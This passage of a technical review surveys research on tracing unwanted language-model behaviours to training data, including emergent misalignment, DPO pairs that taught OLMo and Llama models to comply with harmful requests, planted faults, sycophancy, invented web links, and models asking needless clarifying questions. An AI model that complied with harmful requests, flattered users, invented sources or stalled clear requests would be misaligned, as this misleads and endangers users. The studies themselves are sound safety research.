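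Suppose *v* is (1, 0), the training answer has activations (0.8, 0.3) and the model's own answer has (0.7, 0.1). The vector filter gives a high score of 0.8, but the projection difference is only 0.1 because the model already answers in nearly the same way, so it has little to learn from the example. The last step of the derivation is plausible but not proven, so the low-compute scores need to be tested separately.

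| Method | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

The times for the last two methods do not include computing the inverse Hessian. The projection difference takes longer than the vector filter because the model has to generate its own answer to every training prompt.

### Retraining after the removal

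Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow examples of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four datasets, containing bad medical advice, insecure code, mistakes in school mathematics and objectionable opinions. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained. Another language model then rated how "evil" or flattering the answers were, from 0 to 100.

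Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the scores, and this worked better with Concept Influence than with ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Conversely, training on only the most influential examples from the insecure-code dataset produced an evil score of about 10, compared with about 1 for the whole dataset.

The methods that need less compute outperformed ordinary influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as the medical advice and the opinions did. For the mathematical mistakes, which have little in common with questions about character, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. Its speed is therefore most useful when a developer already knows that the faulty data resembles the unwanted behaviour.

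The simplest method did best on a real dataset, OASST1, which contains over 10,000 branching conversations written by people. About 2–3% of its content is toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training only on the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil score of 0.8. The reduction in evil score is small in absolute terms because even the model trained on unfiltered data scored near the bottom of the 100-point scale.

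Kowal and colleagues recommend the slower, gradient-based methods when the training data and the behaviour are far apart. An advantage of the vector methods is that a developer can run them before fine-tuning.

### The data behind a single attention head

Attribution can also target one part of a network. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, apply it to induction heads, which copy the token that followed an earlier match for the current token. They replace *φ* with a measure of how well one head does this, and restrict the gradients and *H* to that head's weights. This gives each training sample a score for how much it contributed to the head's development.

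They tested the scores on four small Pythia language models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, during the part of training in which induction heads appear. Ignoring the gradients of the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, slowed the heads' development, and repeating those samples sped it up. Ignoring or repeating the same number of random samples had almost no effect.

The most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database records and meaningless strings of repeated letters. That makes sense for a head that completes repeated patterns. It also makes random samples a weak baseline, and samples found by a plain search for repetitive text would be a stricter one.

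The influential samples changed the speed of learning more than its outcome. The heads eventually became about equally strong whether the researchers removed the samples or repeated them, and some induction ability developed even when training ignored a random 95% of the data. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) had similarly found that no small set of examples was critical to learning a concept. If examples throughout the data support a behaviour, deleting the highest-ranked ones may only delay it.

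### Preference pairs that taught a model to comply

Unwanted behaviour often has a narrower origin in post-training, the later stages of training when developers shape how a model responds to users. Developers commonly start with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then use direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

After supervised fine-tuning, the open language model OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), it complied with them if they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, but still refused them otherwise. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced this change to individual preference pairs.

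The researchers used the model from before DPO to represent both the behaviour and the training data. They collected 150 harmful requests that the earlier version refused and the later one answered. For each request, they averaged the activations over each answer's tokens and subtracted the refusal's average from the other. The mean of these differences served as the probe. They then calculated the same kind of difference for every preference pair, subtracting the rejected answer from the chosen one, and ranked the pairs by their cosine similarity to the probe:

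score = (*p* · *d*) / (‖*p*‖ · ‖*d*‖)

If the probe *p* is (1, 2) and the difference *d* for a pair is (2, 1), the score is 4/5, or 0.8. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns *d* into (−2, −1) and the score into −0.8. The real scores ranged from 0.59 to −0.63. In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with an objectionable request and the rejected one refused. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer refused and the rejected one complied, so training on the dataset encouraged both behaviours.

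To test the ranking, the researchers changed the data and repeated the DPO training. They measured harmful answers to 120 requests from real conversations that they had not used to build the probe.

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all answers from four of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% |

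Removing the 30,000 pairs did not reduce the model's mathematics or instruction-following scores, or make it refuse more harmless requests. Swapping the answers slightly reduced its mathematics score.

The most effective repair required only a record of which model wrote each answer, although the researchers used the probe to choose which four models to exclude. Those four models' answers may also account for more than 30,000 pairs, in which case the 84% is partly due to deleting more data.

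Goodfire also compared the probe with rankings from GPT-5-mini, which judged how much more toxic the chosen answer was than the rejected one, and from a gradient-based approximation to influence. The probe achieved the largest reduction overall, but both alternatives did better when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. For a developer who wants to delete as little as possible, a language model that reads the pairs may therefore be a better choice than the probe.

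The probe cost about $30 to run on the whole dataset, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 requests, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from each version of the model, both with and without the instruction about form. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million answers, about four times as many as the judge read in the training data, so the probe may not be cheaper for a developer who uses it only once.

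### Concept differences within preference pairs

All of these methods start from a known behaviour. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead examine a preference dataset before DPO and predict what a model will learn from it. They mainly worked with Dolci, the set of 259,922 preference pairs used to train the OLMo 3 models, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning.

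They passed both answers in every pair through this model and used a sparse autoencoder to break down its activations into about 65,000 concepts. One behaviour is often spread over several narrow concepts, so they grouped concepts that tend to be active together, which gave 814 clusters.

For each pair, a concept scores +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen answer but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case and 0 otherwise. The pair's score for a cluster is the average score of the cluster's concepts. The table shows a made-up cluster of four concepts for refusing a request.

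| Concept | Active in chosen answer | Active in rejected answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5% of tokens | 4% of tokens | 0 |
| Inability to help | 3% | 0% | +1 |
| Ethical objection | 2% | 0.5% | +1 |
| Mention of rules | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The average is 0.5, so this pair rewards refusal.

A score for the whole dataset would hide the difference between rewarding refusals of dangerous requests and rewarding refusals of harmless ones, so the researchers also sorted the pairs into 512 groups by subject. To do this, they added up the concepts in both answers and ignored which answer was preferred, because using the preference to form the groups would itself have produced the differences they were looking for.

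They then compared each cluster's average score inside a group with its average outside it:

Δ = mean score inside the group − mean score outside

If refusal scores 0.05 in the whole dataset and −0.25 in a group of requests for dangerous information, Δ is about −0.3, and the pairs in that group train the model to comply. Subtracting the average outside the group also removes general differences between chosen and rejected answers. For example, if chosen answers are usually longer, more concepts will pass the 1% threshold in them whatever the subject. The researchers kept only differences with the same sign in both halves of the data.

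A second version of the method selects the pairs whose prompts most strongly express a group of concepts, then tests whether their chosen answers differ from the rejected ones in an unusual way. It can detect lessons that apply only to one narrow kind of request.

### What an *R*² of 0.9 measures

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues ran the DPO training and sampled the model's answers to Dolci prompts before and after it. They measured how much more or less common each concept cluster had become in the answers, and compared this change with the difference they had calculated from the preference pairs. The predictions explained 90% of the variation between clusters (*R*² = 0.9). For the version that starts from prompts, *R*² was 0.58. Many of its prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data, so they have less effect on training.

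The 0.9 measures agreement across all the concept clusters, most of which are unrelated to faults, so it does not show that the method can predict nine out of ten faults. Because the prompts came from the training dataset, the figure is little evidence of how well the method would work on unfamiliar prompts. The same autoencoder produced both the predictions and the measurements, so a change that it cannot represent would be missing from both.

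A fairly strong correlation is also to be expected, because DPO is meant to make answers more like the chosen ones. The method is useful in practice because it shows a developer which unintended differences the chosen answers contain. Goodfire, whose researchers carried out the study, has a commercial interest in this result. According to *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company is building the method into Silico, its product for designing models.

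### Correcting the reward

Once a developer has found an unwanted lesson, deleting the pairs that teach it is only one way to prevent a model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues also change the training target. In theory, the best result of preference training is a model whose probabilities are proportional to

*π*₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*) / *β*)

where *π*₀(*y*) is the original model's probability of answer *y*, *r*(*y*) is the reward for it, and *β* limits how far the model may move. With *β* = 1, an accidental reward of 0.7 for bold text would make an answer with bold text about twice as likely as before, relative to an equally good answer without it. Subtracting the 0.7 removes that advantage. Reward shaping does this with a measured concept score *s*(*y*):

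*r*′(*y*) = *r*(*y*) − *λ* · *s*(*y*)

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so the correction has to enter its loss. A loss of the form that the researchers derive is

−ln σ(*β* · *D* + *λ* · *S*)

where *D* measures how far training has already moved the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, and *S* is the concept score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. At the start, *D* is 0. Without the correction, the strength of a pair's pull on the model is proportional to 1 − σ(0) = 0.5. If *λ* · *S* = 2, it falls to 1 − σ(2) = 0.12, because the concept already accounts for most of the preference. If *λ* · *S* = −2, the pull rises to 0.88. The correction therefore weakens pairs that reward the unwanted concept and strengthens pairs that reward its opposite.

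The researchers compared this with three other methods. Filtering removes either whole examples or only the tokens that express the concept. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, so the model learns the behaviour as a response to that instruction instead of as a general habit. Activation steering has a similar purpose but adds the concept's direction to the model's activations during training. The developer removes the instruction or the steering after training.

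### The planted goblins

To test these repairs on a fault with a known cause, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to talk about goblins. They rewrote about 5% of the answers in the supervised data to mention goblins, and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs (13,680) with pairs in which only the chosen answer mentioned them. The trained model brought up goblins in about half its answers to unrelated test questions. All four methods substantially reduced these mentions. They also reduced planted cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and avoidance of conflict to varying degrees, although filtering individual tokens was less effective for these more diffuse traits.

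Goodfire says its pipeline identified the goblins and removed them, but the paper's experiment is better evidence for the removal. The researchers already knew the trait and built the concept's direction from answers they had generated to show it. A search for the word "goblin" would also have found the faulty examples. Planted faults may be a poor guide to natural ones, since *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how visible a planted fault is to analysis depends on how researchers generate the data and train the fault in.

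The choice of goblins refers to a real fault, which OpenAI described in 2026 in "Where the Goblins Came From". Bhalla and colleagues cite it as a case of models exploiting accidental patterns to increase their reward. They also cite OpenAI's 2025 account of sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, as behaviour that developers did not intend to teach.

### Restoring refusals of harmful requests

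The analysis found a safety fault in Dolci that had not been planted. In many preference pairs, the rejected answer refused an unsafe request and the chosen answer complied, often because the request was presented as fiction. The analysis therefore predicted that DPO would weaken the model's refusals. Standard safety tests confirmed this for Llama-3.1-8B, the 7B and 32B OLMo models, and a 70B Llama model trained on a different preference dataset. These tests are stronger evidence than the *R*² because they use new prompts and do not depend on the autoencoder.

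DPO also improved general accuracy and made the models refuse fewer harmless requests, so reverting to the earlier version would have lost both benefits. Reward shaping was the most consistent way to restore refusals of harmful requests while keeping most of the improvement in accuracy. Increasing *λ* made the models refuse more harmful requests than they had before DPO. Filtering cannot do this because it only removes examples the models would have learned from.

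Steering worked badly when it was first applied to the chosen answers. Training weakened the effect of the refusal direction itself, as though the model had learned to compensate for the intervention. Steering worked better on the rejected answers, which contained the refusals that DPO was discouraging. Inoculation prompting did not consistently reduce this fault, although it had suppressed the planted ones.

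### Faults that the corrections only partly removed

The theory behind these corrections assumes that a reward is a sum of independent concepts, but real concepts often occur together. For example, DPO on Dolci made Llama-3.1-8B use more bold text, tables, emojis, horizontal rules and em dashes. Attempts to suppress only one of these usually reduced the others too. Scores from the sparse autoencoder affected the other kinds of formatting less than linear probes did, but they also achieved a smaller reduction overall.

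Narrower behaviours were harder to correct. The version of the method that starts from prompts revealed that training on Dolci makes a model include more web links when users ask for help with sensitive subjects. Inspection showed that nearly all these links were invented. The method also revealed that the chosen answers praise users who propose meaningless theories of physics. DPO increased both behaviours, and the best correction for each reduced it on average. Only the reduction in links was statistically reliable, and it did not bring them back to their level before DPO.

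Flattery may be difficult to correct because the physics examples contain so little information about it. The model already scored highly on general tests of sycophancy before DPO, and DPO hardly changed the result. Strengthening the correction brought sycophancy back to about its earlier level but no lower, and eventually made the model less accurate. By contrast, rewarding playfulness in every preference pair easily made the model more playful, though somewhat less accurate.

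The method also found examples of an oddly specific genre of crude fan fiction, in which the chosen answers were enthusiastic stories and the rejected answers were refusals. A developer would hardly have thought to search for this genre, which shows how the analysis can add to an ordinary data search. The researchers could then remove the examples with a simple text search, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They later found a much larger group of similar examples in the supervised fine-tuning data, which the model had learned from before DPO.

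## Scoring models and benchmarks concept by concept

Developers often discover a model's weaknesses through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The result is usually a single average, which can hide large differences. In one analysis of MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, the overall score was 54%, but scores on individual topics ranged from 27% to 74%. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason to break scores down much further. Its method, Competency Gaps, uses the concepts in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, as Maty Bohacek's earlier study of blind spots in image generators did.

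A benchmark's average score also depends on its mix of questions. Suppose 80 out of 100 questions are about biology. A model that gets 90% of these right and 40% of the others scores 80% overall, which beats a model that gets 75% right in every subject. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) proposes Harmony, an entropy-based measure of how evenly a model performs across a benchmark's subject areas, and recommends reporting it alongside accuracy.

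Sorting questions by subject only partly solves the problem, because one question can require several skills. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, includes a question about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. The model has to avoid assumptions about age and also keep track of who is who, as Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) explains. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) argue that scores often overstate what a model can do because they hide this mix of skills.

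### From activations to two scores

Competency Gaps lets one question count towards many concepts. A program runs the question through a language model and passes the activations from one layer to a sparse autoencoder. The strength of a concept in question *i*, which has *n*_i tokens, is its average activation:

*s*_i = (1/*n*_i) · Σ (activation on token *j*), summed over all tokens *j* of the question

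Dividing by the number of tokens stops long questions from dominating the results, but it also weakens brief signals. A concept with an activation of 2 on a single token has a strength of 0.1 in a 20-token question, but only 0.01 in a 200-token question.

The coverage score measures how much of a concept a benchmark contains:

coverage = (total strength of the concept) / (average total strength of all concepts)

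If a dictionary has four concepts with total strengths of 1, 5, 2 and 0, the average is 2 and the coverage scores are 0.5, 2.5, 1 and 0. For a suite of benchmarks, the program averages each concept's coverage across the benchmarks. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept missing if this average is below a threshold they give as *e*⁻⁵, or about 0.007. Of the remaining concepts, they call the lowest tenth underrepresented and the highest tenth overrepresented.

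The model score is an average of the model's results, weighted by the strength of the concept:

*χ* = Σ *m*_i · *s*_i / Σ *s*_i

Here *m*_i is the model's score on question *i*, from 0 to 1. The table shows a concept that is strongest in the one question the model got wrong.

| Question | Score *m* | Strength *s* | *m* · *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
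| Total | 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The ordinary average is 2/3, or 0.67, while the concept's score is 0.4 / 1.0 = 0.4.

A concept's overall score is the unweighted mean of its scores on the benchmarks in which it is active, so a single question can have a lot of influence. If a concept scores 0 on one question in one benchmark and 0.8 over 500 questions in another, its overall score is 0.4.

### Llama and Gemma on ten benchmarks

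Bohacek and colleagues first applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, using ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. Llama's autoencoder has about 65,000 concepts and Gemma's about 16,000.

Coverage was very uneven, with high scores for a few concepts and low scores for most. In Llama's dictionary, the ten best-covered concepts included Premier League football and a marker for the start of a new conversation. The marker's high rank is probably an effect of the format. The formula adds up activation strengths, so a concept that is strongly active at the start of every text will rank high whatever the benchmark tests.

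The benchmark suite as a whole lacked 314 of Llama's concepts, about 1%. These included an assistant explaining its limitations, an assistant explaining why it needs more information, and compliance with regulations. Every benchmark except Vectara, which tests factual accuracy, lacked at least 30% of the concepts.

Most of these absences are harmless, because a mathematics test does not need to cover football, for example. Bohacek and colleagues asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which concepts could plausibly affect accuracy on each benchmark. The share of concepts in Llama's dictionary judged relevant ranged from 4.9% for WinoGrande, a test of reasoning, to 34.5% for Vectara. But some relevant concepts were missing from the benchmarks. AGI Eval, another reasoning benchmark, did not cover the objective assessment of evidence, and Social IQA, which tests social reasoning, did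 not cover instructions about how someone should behave.

Llama's highest model scores were for concepts such as looping through a sequence in code and expressing a commitment to help. Its lowest included politely rejecting inappropriate requests and maintaining professional boundaries. Historical dates, cooking times, palindromes and the addition sign also scored low. Bohacek and colleagues see a bias towards sycophancy, because agreeable concepts scored high and their opposites scored low.

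On these benchmarks, the program measures concepts in the question and takes *m*_i from the benchmark's own marking. A low score for a refusal concept therefore means that Llama often gave wrong answers to questions whose text activated that concept, even if the correct answer had nothing to do with refusing. It does not show that Llama complied with requests it should have refused, and none of the ten benchmarks mainly tests refusal. Similar concepts, such as maintaining boundaries during roleplay, were among the least covered in the suite, so some of these scores may depend on very few questions.

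The definition of a model gap makes this more of a concern. Bohacek and colleagues use the same small threshold as for coverage, so a concept is a gap only if its score is close to zero. Taken literally, this definition requires the model to have failed almost every question in which the concept was active. That is unlikely for a concept that occurs in hundreds of questions, but a concept that occurs in only one is a gap whenever the model gets that question wrong. More than 8,000 of Llama's concepts count as gaps.

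### Three more models and a wider choice of benchmarks

The version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, adds Mistral 7B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It also covers widely used benchmarks outside the main suite, including MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and SWE-Bench, a set of bug-fixing tasks from real software. For the three added models, the lists of best and worst concepts include only those active in at least five benchmarks and 50 questions. This is a sensible safeguard, but no such minimum is stated for the Llama results.

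Refusal is not among the worst concepts listed for these models. Qwen's worst were time-related words, code snippets, and governments and locations. The DeepSeek model did well on variables and mathematical notation but badly on multi-digit numbers and boxed final answers. Weakness with dates and times therefore appears in more than one model, while the evidence on refusal comes mainly from Llama. The comparison is rough because many of the labels for Qwen and Mistral are only a few words long, and some of Mistral's are incoherent.

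Bohacek and colleagues also changed the calculation for Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. Llama scores 1 if its answer wins and 0 if it loses, and the program measures concepts in both the prompt and the answers. A concept's score can therefore depend on what a model wrote as well as what someone asked.

The coverage results from the wider set are easier to check than the model scores. In SWE-Bench, compilation and computer security were among the least covered concepts, and none of its twelve software projects is a compiler or a security tool. In MMLU, the researchers looked for pairs of concepts that rarely occurred together. Two such pairs, historical events with the Middle East and Cuba with military conflict, suggested that the benchmark had no questions about the Arab Spring or the Cuban Missile Crisis. The researchers report that a keyword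 search and a manual review found none. These checks did not use the autoencoder, so their result does not depend on the labels being right.

### Hard questions, wrong labels and invisible concepts

A concept can score low because the questions it occurs in are hard for other reasons. Suppose question 2 in the example mentions a date and requires a difficult division. If the concepts for dates and division are both active at 0.6, they receive the same low score, although only the division caused the error. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave a correction for difficulty to future work.

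One possible correction would use other models' results as a measure of difficulty. If other models average 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 on the three questions, their weighted score for the concept is

0.1 · 0.9 + 0.6 · 0.1 + 0.3 · 0.8 = 0.39

The original model's 0.40 is then normal for questions of this kind. If the other models average 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, their weighted score is 0.81, and the 0.40 points to a weakness specific to this model. The correction would hide any weakness all the models share, so a developer would still need to look at the uncorrected scores.

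The labels are another source of error. One of Llama 3.1 8B's low-scoring concepts concerned adjusting the contrast of photographs, although the model cannot process images. The researchers found that the texts that activated this concept were Photoshop scripts, tutorials and information about edited images. A developer who read only the label would have tested the wrong ability. The palindrome concept has a similar problem because its label refers to code and explanations for checking palindromes, which is different from recognising a palindrome.

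Agreement with earlier research is also weak support for the method. Bohacek and colleagues count it as validation that the method found weaknesses known from other studies, such as trouble with time and with letters. But with thousands of low-scoring concepts, and a language model helping to group and summarise them, some would probably match known weaknesses by chance.

Like the blind-spot method for image generators, Competency Gaps can't score any concept missing from its dictionary. A subject entirely absent from training might be the model's most serious weakness and still have no score.

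Another model's dictionary might contain the missing concept. When Bohacek and colleagues analysed Llama's results using Gemma's activations and autoencoder, they found similar themes, although individual concepts did not match one to one. For example, Llama's concept for explaining how long something takes corresponded to Gemma's broader concept for dates and sequences of numbers. This similarity makes the method usable for models that have no autoencoder of their own. But it also weakens one of their arguments for using an autoencoder instead of ordinary text embeddings, that the results reflect what the tested model itself represents, because the scores may mostly reflect the content of the questions.

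### Checks on the scores

Bohacek and colleagues repeated the whole analysis 100 times, leaving out a random 20% of the questions each time. The standard deviation was 0.014 for Llama's model scores and 0.025 for coverage. The scores are therefore stable, but resampling does not address the problem of difficulty, because a concept that occurs in hard questions will still occur in hard questions in almost every random sample.

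In another check, they removed the 100 questions most strongly associated with Llama's 100 best concepts, and the median model score fell by 0.6%. Removing the questions associated with the 100 worst concepts raised it by 1.3%. Arithmetic alone would produce similar changes, since removing questions that a model answers well lowers its average whatever those questions have in common. A stricter test would compare these changes with the effect of removing questions that were answered equally well but chosen without using the concepts.

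Only one test varied a suspected cause of a low score, the presence of foreign names. Qwen3-4B scored low on a concept labeled as foreign names, so the researchers wrote a logic question about two people and ran it ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. Qwen answered correctly eight times without the names and three times with them. If the names made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 7% of tests. The test used only one question and compared foreign names with no names. Adding a version with familiar English names would show whether the origin of the names matters or whether any names make the question harder.

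### Comparison with garak, AutoDetect and EvalTree

Several other tools look for weaknesses without using a model's activations. Garak runs prepared prompts that test for safety and security problems. AutoDetect uses three language models, one to divide a task into skills, one to write questions and adapt them to the tested model's mistakes, and one to mark the answers. Bohacek and colleagues again used a language model to match these tools' categories to concepts in the autoencoders, and checked whether Competency Gaps found the same weaknesses. They left out most of garak's 33 categories because many concern deliberate attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

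| Tool and tested model | Categories compared | Gaps found by the tool | Of those, found by Competency Gaps | All categories flagged by Competency Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak, Llama | 11 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| garak, Gemma | 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| AutoDetect, Llama | 116 | 43 | 42 | 115 |
| AutoDetect, Gemma | 116 | 43 | 43 | 116 |

The researchers emphasise that their method, Competency Gaps, recovered between 98% and 100% of the gaps. This is weak evidence because the method flags so many categories. The last column gives the total flagged, adding the gaps found by both methods to those found only by Competency Gaps. A method that flags every category cannot miss a gap, and even flagging nine of garak's 11 categories at random would catch all three of Llama's gaps about half the time. Competency Gaps flags so many categories partly because each one corresponds to several concepts, and a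 category could count as a gap even if some of its concepts did not.

The extra categories could be real weaknesses that the other tools missed, but nobody tested them separately. AutoDetect also writes new questions for the skills it examines, while Competency Gaps relies on existing ones, so AutoDetect gives more direct evidence to a developer with a short list of suspected weaknesses.

EvalTree is closer to Competency Gaps because it also starts from a benchmark's questions. A language model describes the skill that each question requires, and a program groups similar descriptions into a tree. EvalTree flags a branch only if the evaluated model's accuracy on its questions is below a chosen threshold by more than chance would explain. Competency Gaps has no such statistical test for individual concepts.

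For the DeepSeek model on MATH, EvalTree reported weaknesses in finding the properties of polynomial roots and solving systems of linear equations, while Competency Gaps reported weaknesses with multi-digit numbers and boxed answers. EvalTree's descriptions are easier to turn into new questions, but Competency Gaps uses the same concepts across benchmarks, so a developer can combine results from many tests.

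### Comparing datasets and model outputs

Developers can also use autoencoder concepts to find how two collections of text differ, without needing correct answers. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* describes a method in which one model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes all the texts, regardless of who or what wrote them. For each text, a program records each concept's highest activation on any token. This preserves a concept that activates strongly on a single word, which the averaging in Competency Gaps would dilute. The program then compares the two collections, and researchers treat each large difference as a hypothesis to check.

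They first tested the method on known differences. A language model rewrote 500 chatbot answers in 13 different tones, and the largest concept differences generally pointed to the right tone. But some labels were misleading. For answers rewritten to be more organised, one of the top three concepts was labelled as being about Qt, a software framework, and other technical names beginning with Q.

To compare models current in 2025, the researchers collected their answers to 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Grok 4 was more likely than the other models to point out ambiguities and offer several interpretations. GPT-OSS-120B used more tables, and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often began with a phrase such as "Of course!". For this comparison, a language model relabelled the concepts using 20 examples each and summarised the differences. To check each hypothesis, a language model then judged whether each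 answer had the property.

That final check makes these findings more reliable than a list of concept labels. On average, the properties confirmed for each of the three models were 26 to 47 percentage points more common in that model than in the other model that showed them most. These averages exclude hypotheses that failed the check, so they don't measure how often the method is right.

The researchers also had a language model compare the answers without an autoencoder. It found smaller differences on average and used 25.3 million tokens for the three comparisons, while the autoencoder method used 3.5 million. Stored activations can also be reused for later questions about the same texts. But when the researchers tried to group tweets by sentiment or emotion, neither autoencoder concepts nor ordinary text embeddings produced groups that matched the human labels well.

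A related method is to search for concepts that occur together more often than expected. In chatbot answers, for instance, offensive content tended to occur with storytelling. The same kind of search on a benchmark could help with the problem of difficulty by showing whether a low-scoring concept, such as dates, usually appears with another, such as long division.

### Turning a gap into a test set

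Once a developer has confirmed that a benchmark lacks a relevant concept, the next step is to write questions about that concept. As future work, Bohacek and colleagues suggest generating these questions by prompting a language model with the concept's label, or by strengthening the concept's activation while a model writes.

Higher coverage alone would not make the new questions good. For example, an arithmetic question about football ticket prices activates a football concept without testing knowledge of football, so someone has to check that each question requires the intended ability and has a correct answer. Using pairs of questions that differ only in the concept, like the versions with and without names, would also keep difficulty nearly constant.

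Fixing a weakness revealed by a new test usually requires changing the model's training data. To find out whether the concept scores help, a developer could use the retraining comparison suggested for missing images, adding examples chosen by concept score to one copy's training data and examples chosen without the scores to the other's. None of these examples should appear in the new test. The developer would then run both copies on that test and the old benchmarks, because narrow training can damage other abilities, as it did in LLaVA.

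Bohacek and colleagues did not build a new test set or retrain a model, so the benefit of Competency Gaps for either purpose is unproven. There is some evidence for the general approach, since AutoDetect and EvalTree report that training data aimed at the weaknesses they found improved language models. Neither tool uses a model's activations, so these results do not show that autoencoder concepts would be a better guide than descriptions of the questions.

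## Checking a diagnosis and repairing the model

A low concept score or a successful probe gives a developer a possible explanation for a fault. Acting on a wrong explanation wastes the cost of a repair and may cause new damage. These checks run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Compare the method with a simpler one, such as a keyword search.
2. Change the suspected cause inside the model, and compare the effect with that of a random change.
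3. Predict a failure that nobody has looked for yet, and test the prediction.
4. Repair the model.
5. Retest it on cases that played no part in the diagnosis or the repair.
6. Look for damage to abilities that the repair should have left alone.

### Models that ask needless questions

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) applies most of these checks to a small fault in some language models, which ask for clarification when a request is already clear. In the test, a model receives a request such as "Ship the Sam draft now" and a list of three items, and must either act on one item or ask a question. Each request appears twice with the same wording, once with a list that makes it clear and once with a list that makes it ambiguous. The analysis requires models that follow the reply format and that ask about some clear requests and act on others. Only five of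 13 model families did this. Four of the five asked needlessly 84% to 90% of the time, and Phi-4 did so 36% of the time.

The researchers had started with a different fault, in which three models repeated a question the user had already answered. The repetition stopped when the surrounding program showed the model its own previous question. The cause was in the program, so no analysis of the weights could have found it.

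For the needless questions, a linear probe predicted almost perfectly whether a model was about to ask or act. That proved little, because a simple classifier that used only the contents of the prompt could also predict the behaviour. The researchers therefore intervened on the activation *h* at the last token of the prompt:

*h*′ = *h* + (*c* − *w* · *h*) · *w*

Here *w* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and *c* is the new value along it. Suppose the value averages +2 when a model asks and −2 when it acts. The researchers went past the acting average by the full gap between the two, which here gives *c* = −6. This turned 72% to 100% of needless questions in unseen cases into correct actions, depending on the family. Random directions changed at most one case in 74. Setting *c* to the acting average, −2 in this example, changed only 12% to 20% of cases in four families. The direction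 affects the decision, but the strong result depends on values outside the model's usual range.

A separate probe for ambiguity showed that four of the families represented the request as clear even while they asked about it. Changing this representation did not affect the decision to ask. The obvious repair, improving the models' recognition of ambiguity, would therefore have targeted a part that was not causing the problem.

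The study also shows why a developer should test the unmodified model first. An error in the test program attached the next speaker's label to OLMo-3's replies, so the program misread correct actions. This made the original model look worse than it was and every repair look better. Zavattari and colleagues found the error when the model's scores did not match its earlier behaviour.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler probes

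*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., ICML 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether a name belonged to a basketball player. The researchers trained five ordinary kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks, on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text. For the autoencoder version, they rewrote the activations as concepts, kept the 16 or 128 that differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those.

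If a researcher tries many methods and reports the best test score, some method will win by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues instead chose the best method for each task on validation data and scored it on separate test data, both with and without autoencoder probes among the options. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, while an autoencoder probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. Adding the autoencoder probe then lowers the final score from 0.89 to 0.87, because the probe is chosen for its higher validation score.

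With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Autoencoders also gave no average improvement with small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test texts that differed from the training texts. The researchers had expected them to help more in these difficult conditions, since a concept that is already separated should need fewer examples. One concept detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the concept was not active on the French phrase.

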